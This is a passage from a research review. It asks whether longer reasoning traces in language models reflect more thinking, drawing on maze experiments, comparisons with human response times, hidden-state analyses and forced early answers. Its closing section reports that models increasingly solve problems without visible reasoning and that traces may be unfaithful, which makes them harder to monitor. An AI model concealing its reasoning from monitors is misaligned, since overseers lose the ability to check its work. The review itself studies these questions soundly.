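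Training on the selected traces raised the smallest model's average score on six benchmarks from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct traces from the same larger model raised it only to 49.3%. All four models scored higher with the selected traces than with the random ones, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. This suggests that effort which adds up properly helps accuracy. But the tests capped responses at 10,240 tokens, so if the selection also favoured shorter traces, some of the gain could come from finishing within the limit.

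### Mazes unlike the training mazes

A model may also have learned to match length to difficulty only for familiar problems. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Performative Thinking?* by training a model from random weights, which gave them complete control over what it learned from. They trained it only on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how the A* search algorithm had solved it.

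A* finds a shortest path by repeatedly exploring the most promising cell. It scores each cell by adding the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

For example, if the start is at column 18, row 11 and the goal is at column 15, row 12, the goal is three columns and one row away, so $h$ is 4 at the start. A step towards the goal gives $g = 1$ and $h = 3$, a total of 4, while a step away from it gives $g = 1$ and $h = 5$, a total of 6. A* therefore explores the cell with the total of 4 first. The training record lists every cell the algorithm adds or explores, so its length is proportional to the number of operations, which Palod and colleagues use as their measure of difficulty.

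All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. On 1,000 new mazes of this kind, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were visibly longer when A*'s were longer. On grids with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops, this relationship disappeared. The model did worst on what should have been the easiest task, grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved 5 out of 100, and on some it kept writing until it hit its 32,000-token limit.

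Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their results show clearly that the link can hold on familiar problems and fail on others. The broader conclusion is less secure, because they present scatter plots without correlation coefficients and don't measure distance from the training data. They also argue that a correlation on the empty grids would put the points near the line where the model's trace is as long as A*'s, but a model that always wrote twice as much as A* would have a perfect correlation and no points on that line. And since the model failed on 95 of those grids, most of the lengths come from traces that went wrong, which may be weak evidence of how it allocates effort when it can do the task.

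The maze model also differs greatly from large reasoning models. It learned by imitation, so every training example included a trace of the right length. Under reinforcement learning, length depends on what leads to correct answers. Large models have also trained on a wide range of text and problems, so a new puzzle rarely differs as much from their training data as an empty grid did from the single kind of maze this model was trained on. The maze experiment therefore can't show that large models match length to difficulty only by recalling similar problems, but it does show that a good match on familiar problems is weak evidence of a general ability to judge difficulty.

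Evidence about large models is mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. But most of the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wrote steadily more as artificial questions required more steps, and they probably had not memorised a suitable length for each version. A direct test would be to add some empty grids to the maze model's training and see whether trace length then followed difficulty on new empty grids.

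### Why the longer attempt is often the wrong one

Reasoning models write more on harder questions, but their wrong answers also tend to have longer reasoning than their right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that wrong answers took 23% more tokens on average across 25 models, and 86% more for GPT-5, even without counting attempts that ran out of tokens. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated material from a logic textbook into a form a computer can check. Its median failed attempt had four to six times as much reasoning as its median successful one.

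These comparisons mix different questions. Hard questions get both longer reasoning and more wrong answers, so wrong answers would have longer traces on average even if length had no connection with correctness on any single question. In the next example, a model attempts an easy question and a hard one the same number of times. The last three columns show average tokens.

| Question | Attempts that are right | Right attempts | Wrong attempts | All attempts |
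|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 800 | 1,600 | 880 |
| Hard | 40% | 4,000 | 7,000 | 5,800 |
| Both together | 65% | 1,785 | 6,229 | 3,340 |

The wrong attempts are twice as long as the right ones on the easy question and 1.75 times as long on the hard one. Pooling the questions raises the ratio to 3.5. The average length is 880 tokens on the easy question and 5,800 on the hard one. So attempts can be longer on harder questions, while wrong attempts are also longer than right ones on the same question.

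Attempts at the same question vary in length. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training problem and kept the correct ones. The longest correct response to each problem averaged 2,259 tokens, and the shortest averaged 1,051.

Longer attempts are often wrong because a model writes more when it has to find and fix a mistake. Suppose a model makes two attempts at the same equation. In one, it finds a solution, substitutes it back and stops because it fits. In the other, it drops a minus sign, the check fails, and it starts looking for the mistake. It may try another method, get a different answer and have to choose between the two. The slip makes the attempt both longer and more likely to end in a wrong answer. Short attempts can also be wrong, because a model can stop before it has done enough. Guan and colleagues cite a study by Su et al. (2025) that ordered repeated attempts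 by length and found that correctness neither rose nor fell steadily.

Extra reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Guan and colleagues cut reasoning traces at successive points and found that most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Among the steps that did change it, drops became more common relative to gains as the traces went on. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning did harm mainly on complex questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs. On simpler ones, a higher effort setting made no significant difference.

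An estimate of difficulty that the model formed just from reading the question also cannot explain why its attempts at that question differ. Every attempt starts from the same text, so the estimate would be the same each time. Guan and colleagues' overthinking ratio differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two attempts by the same model at the same question, and those differences must arise during the reasoning.

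## Do models spend effort where people do?

Human response times measure difficulty independently of how models perform. Reasoning models tend to write more on problems that people take longer to solve, but the relationship is weaker than the best-known figure suggests. On visual puzzles, models write more when they fail than when they succeed, whereas people spend less time on their failed attempts.

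### Seconds and tokens

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared people with reasoning models in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025). They used seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (if Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, is Ann taller than Cy?), intuitive judgements about short scenarios, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

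The researchers timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. They didn't time the models because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on its effort (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*).

Within each task, problems that took people longer tended to get longer traces from DeepSeek-R1. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.57, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a range of 0.34 to 0.89. Across tasks, the correlation between average time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC puzzles took the most.

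The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven points, and one extreme task can produce a correlation that high. Suppose people average 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 seconds on six tasks, and a model averages 600, 400, 500, 500, 600 and 400 tokens. The correlation is −0.24, so the model shows no sign of writing more where people take longer. Adding a seventh task that takes people 120 seconds and the model 8,000 tokens raises the correlation to 0.97.

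The result doesn't depend that heavily on the ARC puzzles. Hu and Wang left them out and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across the other six tasks, using two GPT-OSS models. With only six tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.99, and two of those tasks are arithmetic.

The tasks also differ in more than difficulty. People have to read a scenario before judging it, and they have to draw a whole grid to answer an ARC puzzle. A model needs more text to discuss a grid than to add two numbers. A model that wrote 100 tokens on every sum and 5,000 on every grid, however hard each one was, could still do very well on this comparison.

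The correlations within tasks are better evidence, because the problems are more alike. But a correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's times. The logic task has only 20 problems, so a correlation of 0.57 there would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. Han-yu Wang reanalysed the same data and found rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for the ARC puzzles across five reasoning models.

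### Choosing the better explanation

Reading time could account for some of the match within tasks, since longer questions take people longer and may draw longer traces. Arthur (2026) removed the influence of reading time in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for some facts. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that a phone rang during the performance.

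Arthur chose this kind of problem because its form doesn't reveal how hard it is, whereas a model could learn that certain types of syllogism are hard. Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 items. Item length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. After Arthur removed the effect of length from response times and token counts, the correlations between them ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models.

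So the models weren't responding only to long questions, although they could still have picked up on other surface cues, such as unusual words. Reasoning training may not explain much of the match between models and people. DeepSeek-R1's correlation of 0.33 was not reliably higher than the 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that Arthur told to think step by step. The length of a single trace is also noisy. When Arthur averaged the lengths from 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B on each item, using a more random sampling setting, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

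People and models tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Because of this overlap, we can't tell from the correlation with human times whether the traces follow human difficulty or model difficulty on this task.

### Three objections and the replies

In 2026, PNAS published three letters criticising the original study, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues.

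In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that models may just have learned how much to write. Training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, so a model could reproduce that pattern without allocating more computation in response to difficulty. To test whether the tokens mattered, they varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much for single-digit addition as for double-digit addition, although people took longer on the double-digit problems.

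De Varda and colleagues replied that trace length is linked to accuracy and captures key dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang, citing that reply, attribute long traces for sums like 2 + 2 to a floor effect, meaning that trace length grows with complexity except among the simplest problems.

The accuracy test shows that the model could often do without the extra tokens, but not why it wrote more on some problems than on others. Longer traces also had little chance to improve accuracy on the easiest tasks, since the reasoning models in Wang's reanalysis solved every arithmetic problem. Learned verbosity is still a plausible explanation, because a habit of writing more on familiar types of hard problem would produce much the same correlations.

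In a letter, Hu questioned whether the traces are faithful. The text in a trace may help the model produce its next words without describing the computation behind the answer, so its length might not measure thinking effort at all. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces don't have to be faithful to predict how long people take. People's spoken accounts of their own thinking aren't a transparent record either. De Varda had already told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the underlying computation probably isn't linguistic.

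That is a reasonable defence of length as a predictor, but it weakens the trace's wording as evidence of judgement. If a trace needn't describe the computation, the phrase "this is a tricky one" doesn't establish that the model estimated the difficulty.

Dujmović argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. A bird and a car both take longer to cover a greater distance, but nobody would infer that the bird has an engine. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is an empirical phenomenon worth explaining, and placed it at the "rational" level, not the algorithmic one. A rational-level explanation covers what a problem requires and how limited resources could sensibly be used, but not how a brain or a network arrives at that use. This makes their claim easier to defend, but it also means that the match alone gives no reason to think that a model contains an estimate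 of difficulty.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people holds when the effort setting changes. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on the six tasks at low, medium and high effort. They also checked whether the models wrote more on the harder type of arithmetic problem in four contrasts: subtraction versus addition, carrying versus no carrying, three numbers versus two, and two digits versus one. With two models and two formats (digits and words), there were 16 comparisons at each setting.

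| Effort setting | Correlation across the six tasks | Sums where the harder version got more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.893 | 16 of 16 |
| Medium | 0.887 | 16 of 16 |
| High | 0.892 | 15 of 16 |

Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to distribute effort over problems, and that the setting only puts an upper limit on that effort. They add that the match with people weakens in models trained to copy another model's traces, which fits this account.

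But the effort setting hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, they were about as long at high effort as at low, and on most of the other tasks the change was small. If trace lengths stay the same, so does their correlation with human times. Hu and Wang recognise that a failed manipulation would make the result uninformative, but they interpret the small change as a finding about what the setting does. They may be right, but the experiment still did little to test whether the correlation holds when effort changes substantially. Effort settings can have much larger effects in other systems. For example, a coding agent in Badertdinov and Golubev's study took 74% more actions at a higher setting.

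Even a setting that doubled every trace wouldn't have tested the correlations within tasks. Hu and Wang calculated those from the logarithm of the token count, $C$, and

$$\log 2C = \log 2 + \log C$$

Doubling adds the same constant to every problem, so the correlation doesn't change. The setting could break the match only if it affected some problems more than others, as a cap that cut off the longest traces would.

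Hu and Wang's statistical test of invariance was also inconclusive. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Theirs were 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference as if it made one. By the convention they follow, a factor must be below one third to count as even moderate evidence of no difference. Each test used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models of the same family.

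The arithmetic results are more informative, though 47 out of 48 overstates them. The setting barely changed the arithmetic traces, so the table's three rows are close to one test repeated three times. The results also contradict Vankov and colleagues less directly than they seem to. The models wrote more for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but Vankov and colleagues expected many more tokens, and this count doesn't measure how large the differences were.

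The most interesting contrast involves carrying. People took reliably longer on sums such as 47 + 38, which need a carry, than on sums such as 42 + 36, but only when the sums were in digits. GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed the same pattern. This is difficult to explain if the model has learned just one typical length for arithmetic. It is less difficult if the model writes out its steps, because a carry adds a step. (A reliable effect in digits and an unreliable one in words also doesn't establish that the two formats differ.)

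### When an attempt fails

All the comparisons so far concern which problems take longer. Wang used the public data from de Varda and colleagues' study to ask a different question: on the same problem, do successful attempts take longer than failed ones? In simplified form, the analysis for people or models separately is:

$$\log t_i = \alpha + \beta c_i + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the length of attempt $i$ in seconds or tokens, and $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The term $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ gives every problem its own baseline, so attempts are compared with others at the same problem. If $\beta$ is 0.24, successful attempts are about 27% longer than failed ones, since $e^{0.24}$ is about 1.27. The table converts Wang's estimates into percentages this way.

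| Task | People's successful attempts, relative to failed | Models' successful attempts, relative to failed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive judgements | 11% longer (not statistically reliable) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

People's successful and failed attempts at ARC look almost equally long when the comparison doesn't account for each puzzle's baseline. People take longer on hard puzzles and fail them more often, which hides the fact that on any one puzzle, successful attempts take longer than failed ones.

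Part of the human result comes from how people answer ARC puzzles. They fill in a grid, so someone who gives up early also skips much of the drawing. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the estimated difference in time between successful and failed attempts fell by about half. The data also don't identify the participants, so some of the difference could come from careful people being both slower and more successful than careless ones.

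The data contain one attempt per model at each puzzle, so Wang compares a model that solved a puzzle with a different model that failed it. On other tasks, repeated attempts by the same model show a similar pattern. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) sampled 100 answers to each question from reasoning models and found that shorter answers were more often correct. For non-reasoning models, length generally made little difference to accuracy.

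Compared with successful traces of the same length, failed traces also contained more hedges such as "wait" and "hmm" on ARC puzzles and repeated more of their own wording on relational problems. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also gave longer wrong answers than right ones on the relational problems, before adjusting for the difficulty of individual problems.

The relational task is an exception. Successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but models' successful attempts were shorter in a joint analysis that used a common baseline for each problem. Most of the data in the joint analysis are human, so the baseline mainly reflects how long people take on each problem. The separate analysis therefore seems a better guide to how models behave on problems that are hard for them. But each of the six models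 made only five to eight errors, too few to put much trust in either result.

### Is it worth another step?

Wang explains these patterns with resource-rational analysis, which treats thinking as something with a cost as well as a benefit. The value of one more unit of thought is:

$$\text{value of continuing} = \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}] - V_{\text{now}} - \text{cost}$$

$V_{\text{now}}$ is the expected value of stopping now with the best answer available, and $\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}]$ is what the solver expects that value to be after one more unit of thought. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and another minute of thought loses 3 points. If that minute would raise the chance of being right from 30% to 35%, the expected net gain is 5 − 3 = 2 points, so it makes sense to continue. If it would raise the chance only to 31%, the expected net gain is 1 − 3 = −2 points, so it makes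 sense to stop. The problem may be equally hard in both cases, but the next minute offers more progress in the first.

On this account, a person who can't see a pattern in the grids gives up because they don't expect another minute to help much. A model might continue because it overestimates the benefit of writing more, because it faces little penalty for using more tokens, or because training rewarded features of long answers regardless of whether the answers were correct. Both people and models can also search for a long time before succeeding, so the account can fit the relational task too.

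That flexibility is also a weakness, because the formula fits almost any pattern if the expected gains and costs are given suitable values, and nobody measured either in these experiments. Wang's proposed experiment with random token budgets would measure the gain from further reasoning. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, persistence could be a good policy even though many of the longest traces fail.

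### What a match with people can show about judgement

Agreement with human times rules out some simple explanations of trace length. A model that padded every answer equally wouldn't show this agreement, and on Arthur's items, neither would one whose trace length depended only on question length. Human times are also independent evidence of registration, because they come from outside the model.

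Similarities between models' effort and people's response times can't establish that models judge difficulty, partly because people's times needn't reflect such a judgement either. Someone who adds three numbers takes longer than someone who adds two, without first deciding that the sum deserves more time. Koriat and colleagues call this data-driven effort. A model could match people closely on such problems even if neither had estimated how hard they were.

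A model that judges its own abilities well should sometimes spend effort differently from people, because different problems are hard for it. The models in Wang's data solved every arithmetic problem, but the GPT-OSS models still wrote more on the problems that slowed people down. Since the models made no errors, differences in their failure rates can't explain this. The number of steps could explain much of it, and so could training text written by people who found those problems harder.

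The opposite results for failed attempts are just as ambiguous. A model that keeps writing on a puzzle it is about to get wrong may not have detected that it is failing, or it may have detected this but continued because its training did not penalize extra tokens.

Problems whose difficulty ranking differs between people and models, like the long sum and the bat-and-ball puzzle, would best separate these explanations. If trace length on those problems followed the model's own failure rate, it would match people's times elsewhere only because the same problems are hard for both. If it followed people's times instead, the model would have learned which problems are hard for people, which is a poor guide to how much work the model itself needs to do.

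## Does a longer trace mean more thinking?

The comparisons with human response times, like most earlier comparisons, measured a model's effort in tokens. Longer traces do take more computation, because a language model runs its input through all its layers once for every token it writes. A trace of 2,000 tokens takes at least twice as much computation as one of 1,000. But token count doesn't measure how much of that computation helps produce the answer. A model stuck in a loop uses as much computation on each repetition as it would on a new idea. A model may also keep writing after its answer has settled, or write out the steps to a result it could have given at once. It can also do part of the work in its layers without writing it down.

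### The path of the hidden states

While a model produces a token, each layer holds a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, treated this list as a point in space that moves along a path as the model writes. If a model just did more of the same on hard problems, the path would get longer but should otherwise look similar.

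They recorded the hidden state at every tenth token and calculated how directly the path led from its start to its end:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Directness is the net displacement (the straight-line distance between the first and last states) divided by the length of the whole path. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has covered 7 km and ended up 5 km from the start, so their directness is 5/7, or about 0.71.

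Longer paths tend to be less direct even if nothing else changes. In a random walk, the path length grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the typical displacement grows only with the square root of that number. Directness, the displacement divided by the path length, is therefore about 10/100 = 0.1 after 100 steps and 20/400 = 0.05 after 400. Since harder problems get longer traces, their paths should look more roundabout for this reason alone. In competitive programming, directness did fall with difficulty, with a median rank correlation of −0.73 for the reasoning models.

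To correct for length, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line for each model and layer that predicts the directness on problem $i$ from the average length of its traces, $N_i$:

$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the directness that length doesn't predict. If the line predicts a directness of 0.05 for 8,000-token traces and a problem with traces of that length has a directness of 0.06, its residual is +0.01. The residuals were then correlated with difficulty, which was estimated from the success rates of 32 models. A positive correlation means that harder problems have more direct paths than the length of their traces predicts.

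The researchers compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models on 500 problems in each of three areas, including satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The table shows the median corrected correlations.

| Area | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
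| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the path changes with difficulty even after correcting for length, but only in the reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B both show the effect, while the ordinary model that serves as their shared baseline doesn't. This supports the idea that reasoning training can change the kind of computation a model does on harder problems as well as the amount. But the effect almost disappears in mathematics, and in satisfiability the ordinary models show it about as strongly, so it isn't a general sign of reasoning training.

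The programming result also depends on the correction for length. Length and difficulty go together, so a correction with slightly the wrong mathematical form can leave an effect of length that looks like an effect of difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives. A correction based on $1/\sqrt{N}$ gave directness results that agreed closely with the main ones (a rank correlation of 0.96). Results from a correction that used logarithms on both sides were unrelated to the main ones (−0.003), and results from comparing traces within bands of similar length tended to run the other way (−0.62). The researchers report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models in programming remained under all of these corrections, though its size varied.

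The meaning of a direct path is also unclear. If two traces are equally long, the more direct one either ended farther from its start or took smaller steps on average. Smaller steps might reflect focused work or repetitive text. In four of the reasoning models, the link between difficulty and directness was accompanied by more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt in the trace. The hidden states depend on the text the model has written, so the wording could be shaping the path.

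A correlation also can't show that a direct path helps. In programming, the reasoning models' corrected correlation was +0.40 among correct attempts and +0.10 among incorrect ones. The change in path may contribute to success, or successful attempts may just end differently.

### Pushing on the difficulty signal

Gjølbye and colleagues also looked for a cause by intervening in DeepSeek-R1-7B. They trained a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict each problem's difficulty from the model's hidden states. The probe identifies a direction in hidden-state space associated with greater difficulty.

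They first removed this direction from the recorded paths, then removed more until a probe could barely predict difficulty. In programming, this took three rounds and changed the corrected correlation only from 0.4829 to 0.4828. The test is less decisive than it looks, because a path through 3,584 dimensions usually keeps its shape when a few are removed.

In the other, more direct test, the researchers pushed the model's hidden state along the difficulty direction while it reasoned about programming problems, by up to three standard deviations either way. If the model used this signal to set the length of its reasoning, pushing towards "harder" should have produced longer traces. But average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens with no steady trend, and pushes in random directions had much the same effect.

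This kind of experiment could show that an estimate of difficulty causes longer reasoning, but the result was negative. However, it tested only one small model and only a signal that a linear probe can find. The model might represent difficulty in some other form, or use it only while reading the question. The reported lengths are also puzzling, because the paper gives a limit of 32,768 tokens for its runs. If many traces were reaching a limit, their length had little room to change.

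### Tokens that settle late

Another approach is to measure how much work the network does on each token. A network revises its prediction of the next token from layer to layer. For a word like "and", the prediction often settles in the early layers, while for the number after an equals sign it may keep changing until the last few. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls tokens whose predictions settle late "deep-thinking tokens".

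To find them, they convert each layer's hidden state into a set of probabilities for the next token and measure how far these are from the final layer's probabilities. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical. A token settles at the first layer $c_t$ where the divergence is 0.5 or less. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a trace's $T$ tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of the network's $L$ layers:

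$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[c_t \geq \lceil 0.85L \rceil\right]$$

In a network with 36 layers, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later.

Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the ratio's correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, while token count's averaged −0.59. These correlations are less impressive than they seem, because the researchers sorted responses into five groups and correlated only the five group averages. The groups also mix easy and hard questions, so a question's difficulty could cause both a low ratio and wrong answers.

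The ratio also measures the share of tokens that settle late (the deep-thinking tokens), not their number. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B solved a geometry problem in 3,725 tokens with a ratio of 19.0%, and failed the same problem in 27,724 tokens with a ratio of 13.9%. The correct attempt therefore had about 710 deep-thinking tokens and the wrong one about 3,850. If each of these tokens is a unit of thought, the model thought more than five times as much when it failed.

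Raising the effort setting lowered the ratio and improved accuracy. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its work over more tokens, so each one needs less revision. A measure of total thinking would have to combine depth and length, and nobody has established how. The study compares the ratio with accuracy, not difficulty, so it doesn't show whether models think more deeply per token on harder problems.

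### What fills the extra length

The mix of steps in a reasoning trace changes with difficulty. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps from DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 mental processes. A language model labelled most of the steps, using instructions refined on steps that the researchers had labelled themselves.

On harder problems, R1 used a larger share of its steps to propose hypotheses or reorganise earlier results, and a smaller share to draw analogies with familiar problems. It therefore changes the mixture of steps as well as taking more of them. But the same changes were also associated with longer traces, so we can't tell whether they come from difficulty or from length.

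The researchers also used ten questions to test whether individual steps mattered. They replaced a step with one that contradicted it, let the model continue, and recorded how often the final answer went wrong. On their scale, where a higher score means the answer depends more on the step, the steps averaged 0.41 before the researchers pruned the less necessary ones and 0.88 afterward. Many steps may thus have been dispensable. However, a model can also recover from a corrupted step because a later one corrects the mistake, in which case the later step was useful.

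### Is the answer already fixed?

A model may also keep reasoning when its answer is no longer going to change. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for this point by forcing early answers. Like Guan and colleagues, they cut traces off and had the model answer from each cut, in this case after every sentence. This gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning. The last change comes at:

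$$t^* = \max\{i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\}$$

The next table gives their results for two models, ignoring brief flips to another answer and back.

| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed | Qwen3-4B: tokens after last change | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort: answer never changed | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort: tokens after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 56.6% | 96.1% | 54.8% |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 43.1% | 63.6% | 46.3% |
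| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 44.7% | 97.3% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 23.5% | 51.8% | 14.6% | 51.9% |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions overall. That average is low largely because reasoning almost never changed the answer on the tool task. In mathematics, the answer changed on about three quarters of the problems. The token percentages must leave out traces in which the answer never changed, since the tool task's figure would otherwise be close to 100%. On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the tokens still came after the last change.

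Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions more closely in *Reasoning Theater*, using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They forced the models to answer early, trained probes to predict the final answer from the hidden states, and had a separate language model read the trace and judge whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could predict the final answer from near the start, long before the separate language model could find one in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved gradually.

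Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Token counts could therefore understate how much useful reasoning increases with difficulty. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on a recall question and 3,000 on a science question. If 80% of the first trace and 30% of the second are unnecessary, the useful parts are 200 and 2,100 tokens. The second trace is three times as long but contains over ten times as much useful reasoning.

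An early answer may not be settled, though. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* counts from the first step at which a forced answer matches the final one, but on a question with four options, a random guess would match a quarter of the time. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) reports that forced answers often agreed with each other within the first tenth of a trace, but that these early answers were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished reasoning. Two wordings of the request for an answer also produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth and 16% in the final third, so the request itself may be producing a guess early on.

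Another weakness of probes is that they may detect an answer the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a model's hidden state must contain the name of a possible answer just before the model writes it. Immediately before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, and the probe for the final answer only 22.1%, close to chance. But with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. That setting is much closer to Boppana and colleagues' recall questions, so their main result probably doesn't come only from reading the next word.

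Some tasks need the written steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model that had to answer immediately from the question alone was right 1.5% of the time. Among the attempts that succeeded, fewer than 5% had the correct answer after the first step, and accuracy rose as the steps accumulated. The written steps therefore seem to produce the answer when the model can't get it without writing, and to come after the answer when it can.

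### Checks that confirm the answer

Much of the text after a trace's first answer looks like checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark each place where a trace reached a possible answer, and compared every answer with the one before it.

The new answer matched the old one more than 90% of the time. Even a perfect checker would mostly confirm first answers if most of them were right, so this figure alone doesn't show that checking is useless. The effect on accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If first answers are right 70% of the time, a gain of 3 points means that checking fixes, on balance, one wrong answer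 in ten.

Models also checked their answers more on the easier problem sets than on the harder ones, where the first answer came later in the trace. Chen, Xu and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek-R1 went through more solutions on easier problems.

Chen, Wu and colleagues found even less benefit. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning. Similarly, the models in Halim and colleagues' study sometimes approved faulty code after testing it in their reasoning.

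Better checking seems possible. The researchers took 62 wrong answers that R1 or QwQ had failed to correct, and prompted the model to work out what had gone wrong, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of them. But they used the prompt only on wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would have made a model abandon a right one. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, may check more effectively without such a prompt, since its correct traces contained relatively more self-monitoring than its incorrect ones.

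Continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer rarely does harm, at least in one small model. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%, reached a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one. So the extra tokens usually don't change the result.

Expressions such as "wait" are sometimes meaningful, however. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. The evidence was mixed on whether these expressions and the shifts happened at the same moment. Such phrases may indicate that the model is uncertain about the question overall, without marking the point where it changes its answer.

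### Work that leaves no text

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Some providers also show only a summary of the trace, so the visible text can be much shorter than what the model wrote.

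A short trace is weak evidence of little thought. The model may have recalled the answer, worked it out in its layers, or stopped too soon. The same length can also mean different things for different models. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues could read the full-size DeepSeek-R1's final answer from early in the trace, but the answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter version became readable mainly in the second half. A 100-token trace might therefore be enough for the large model but leave the small one guessing.

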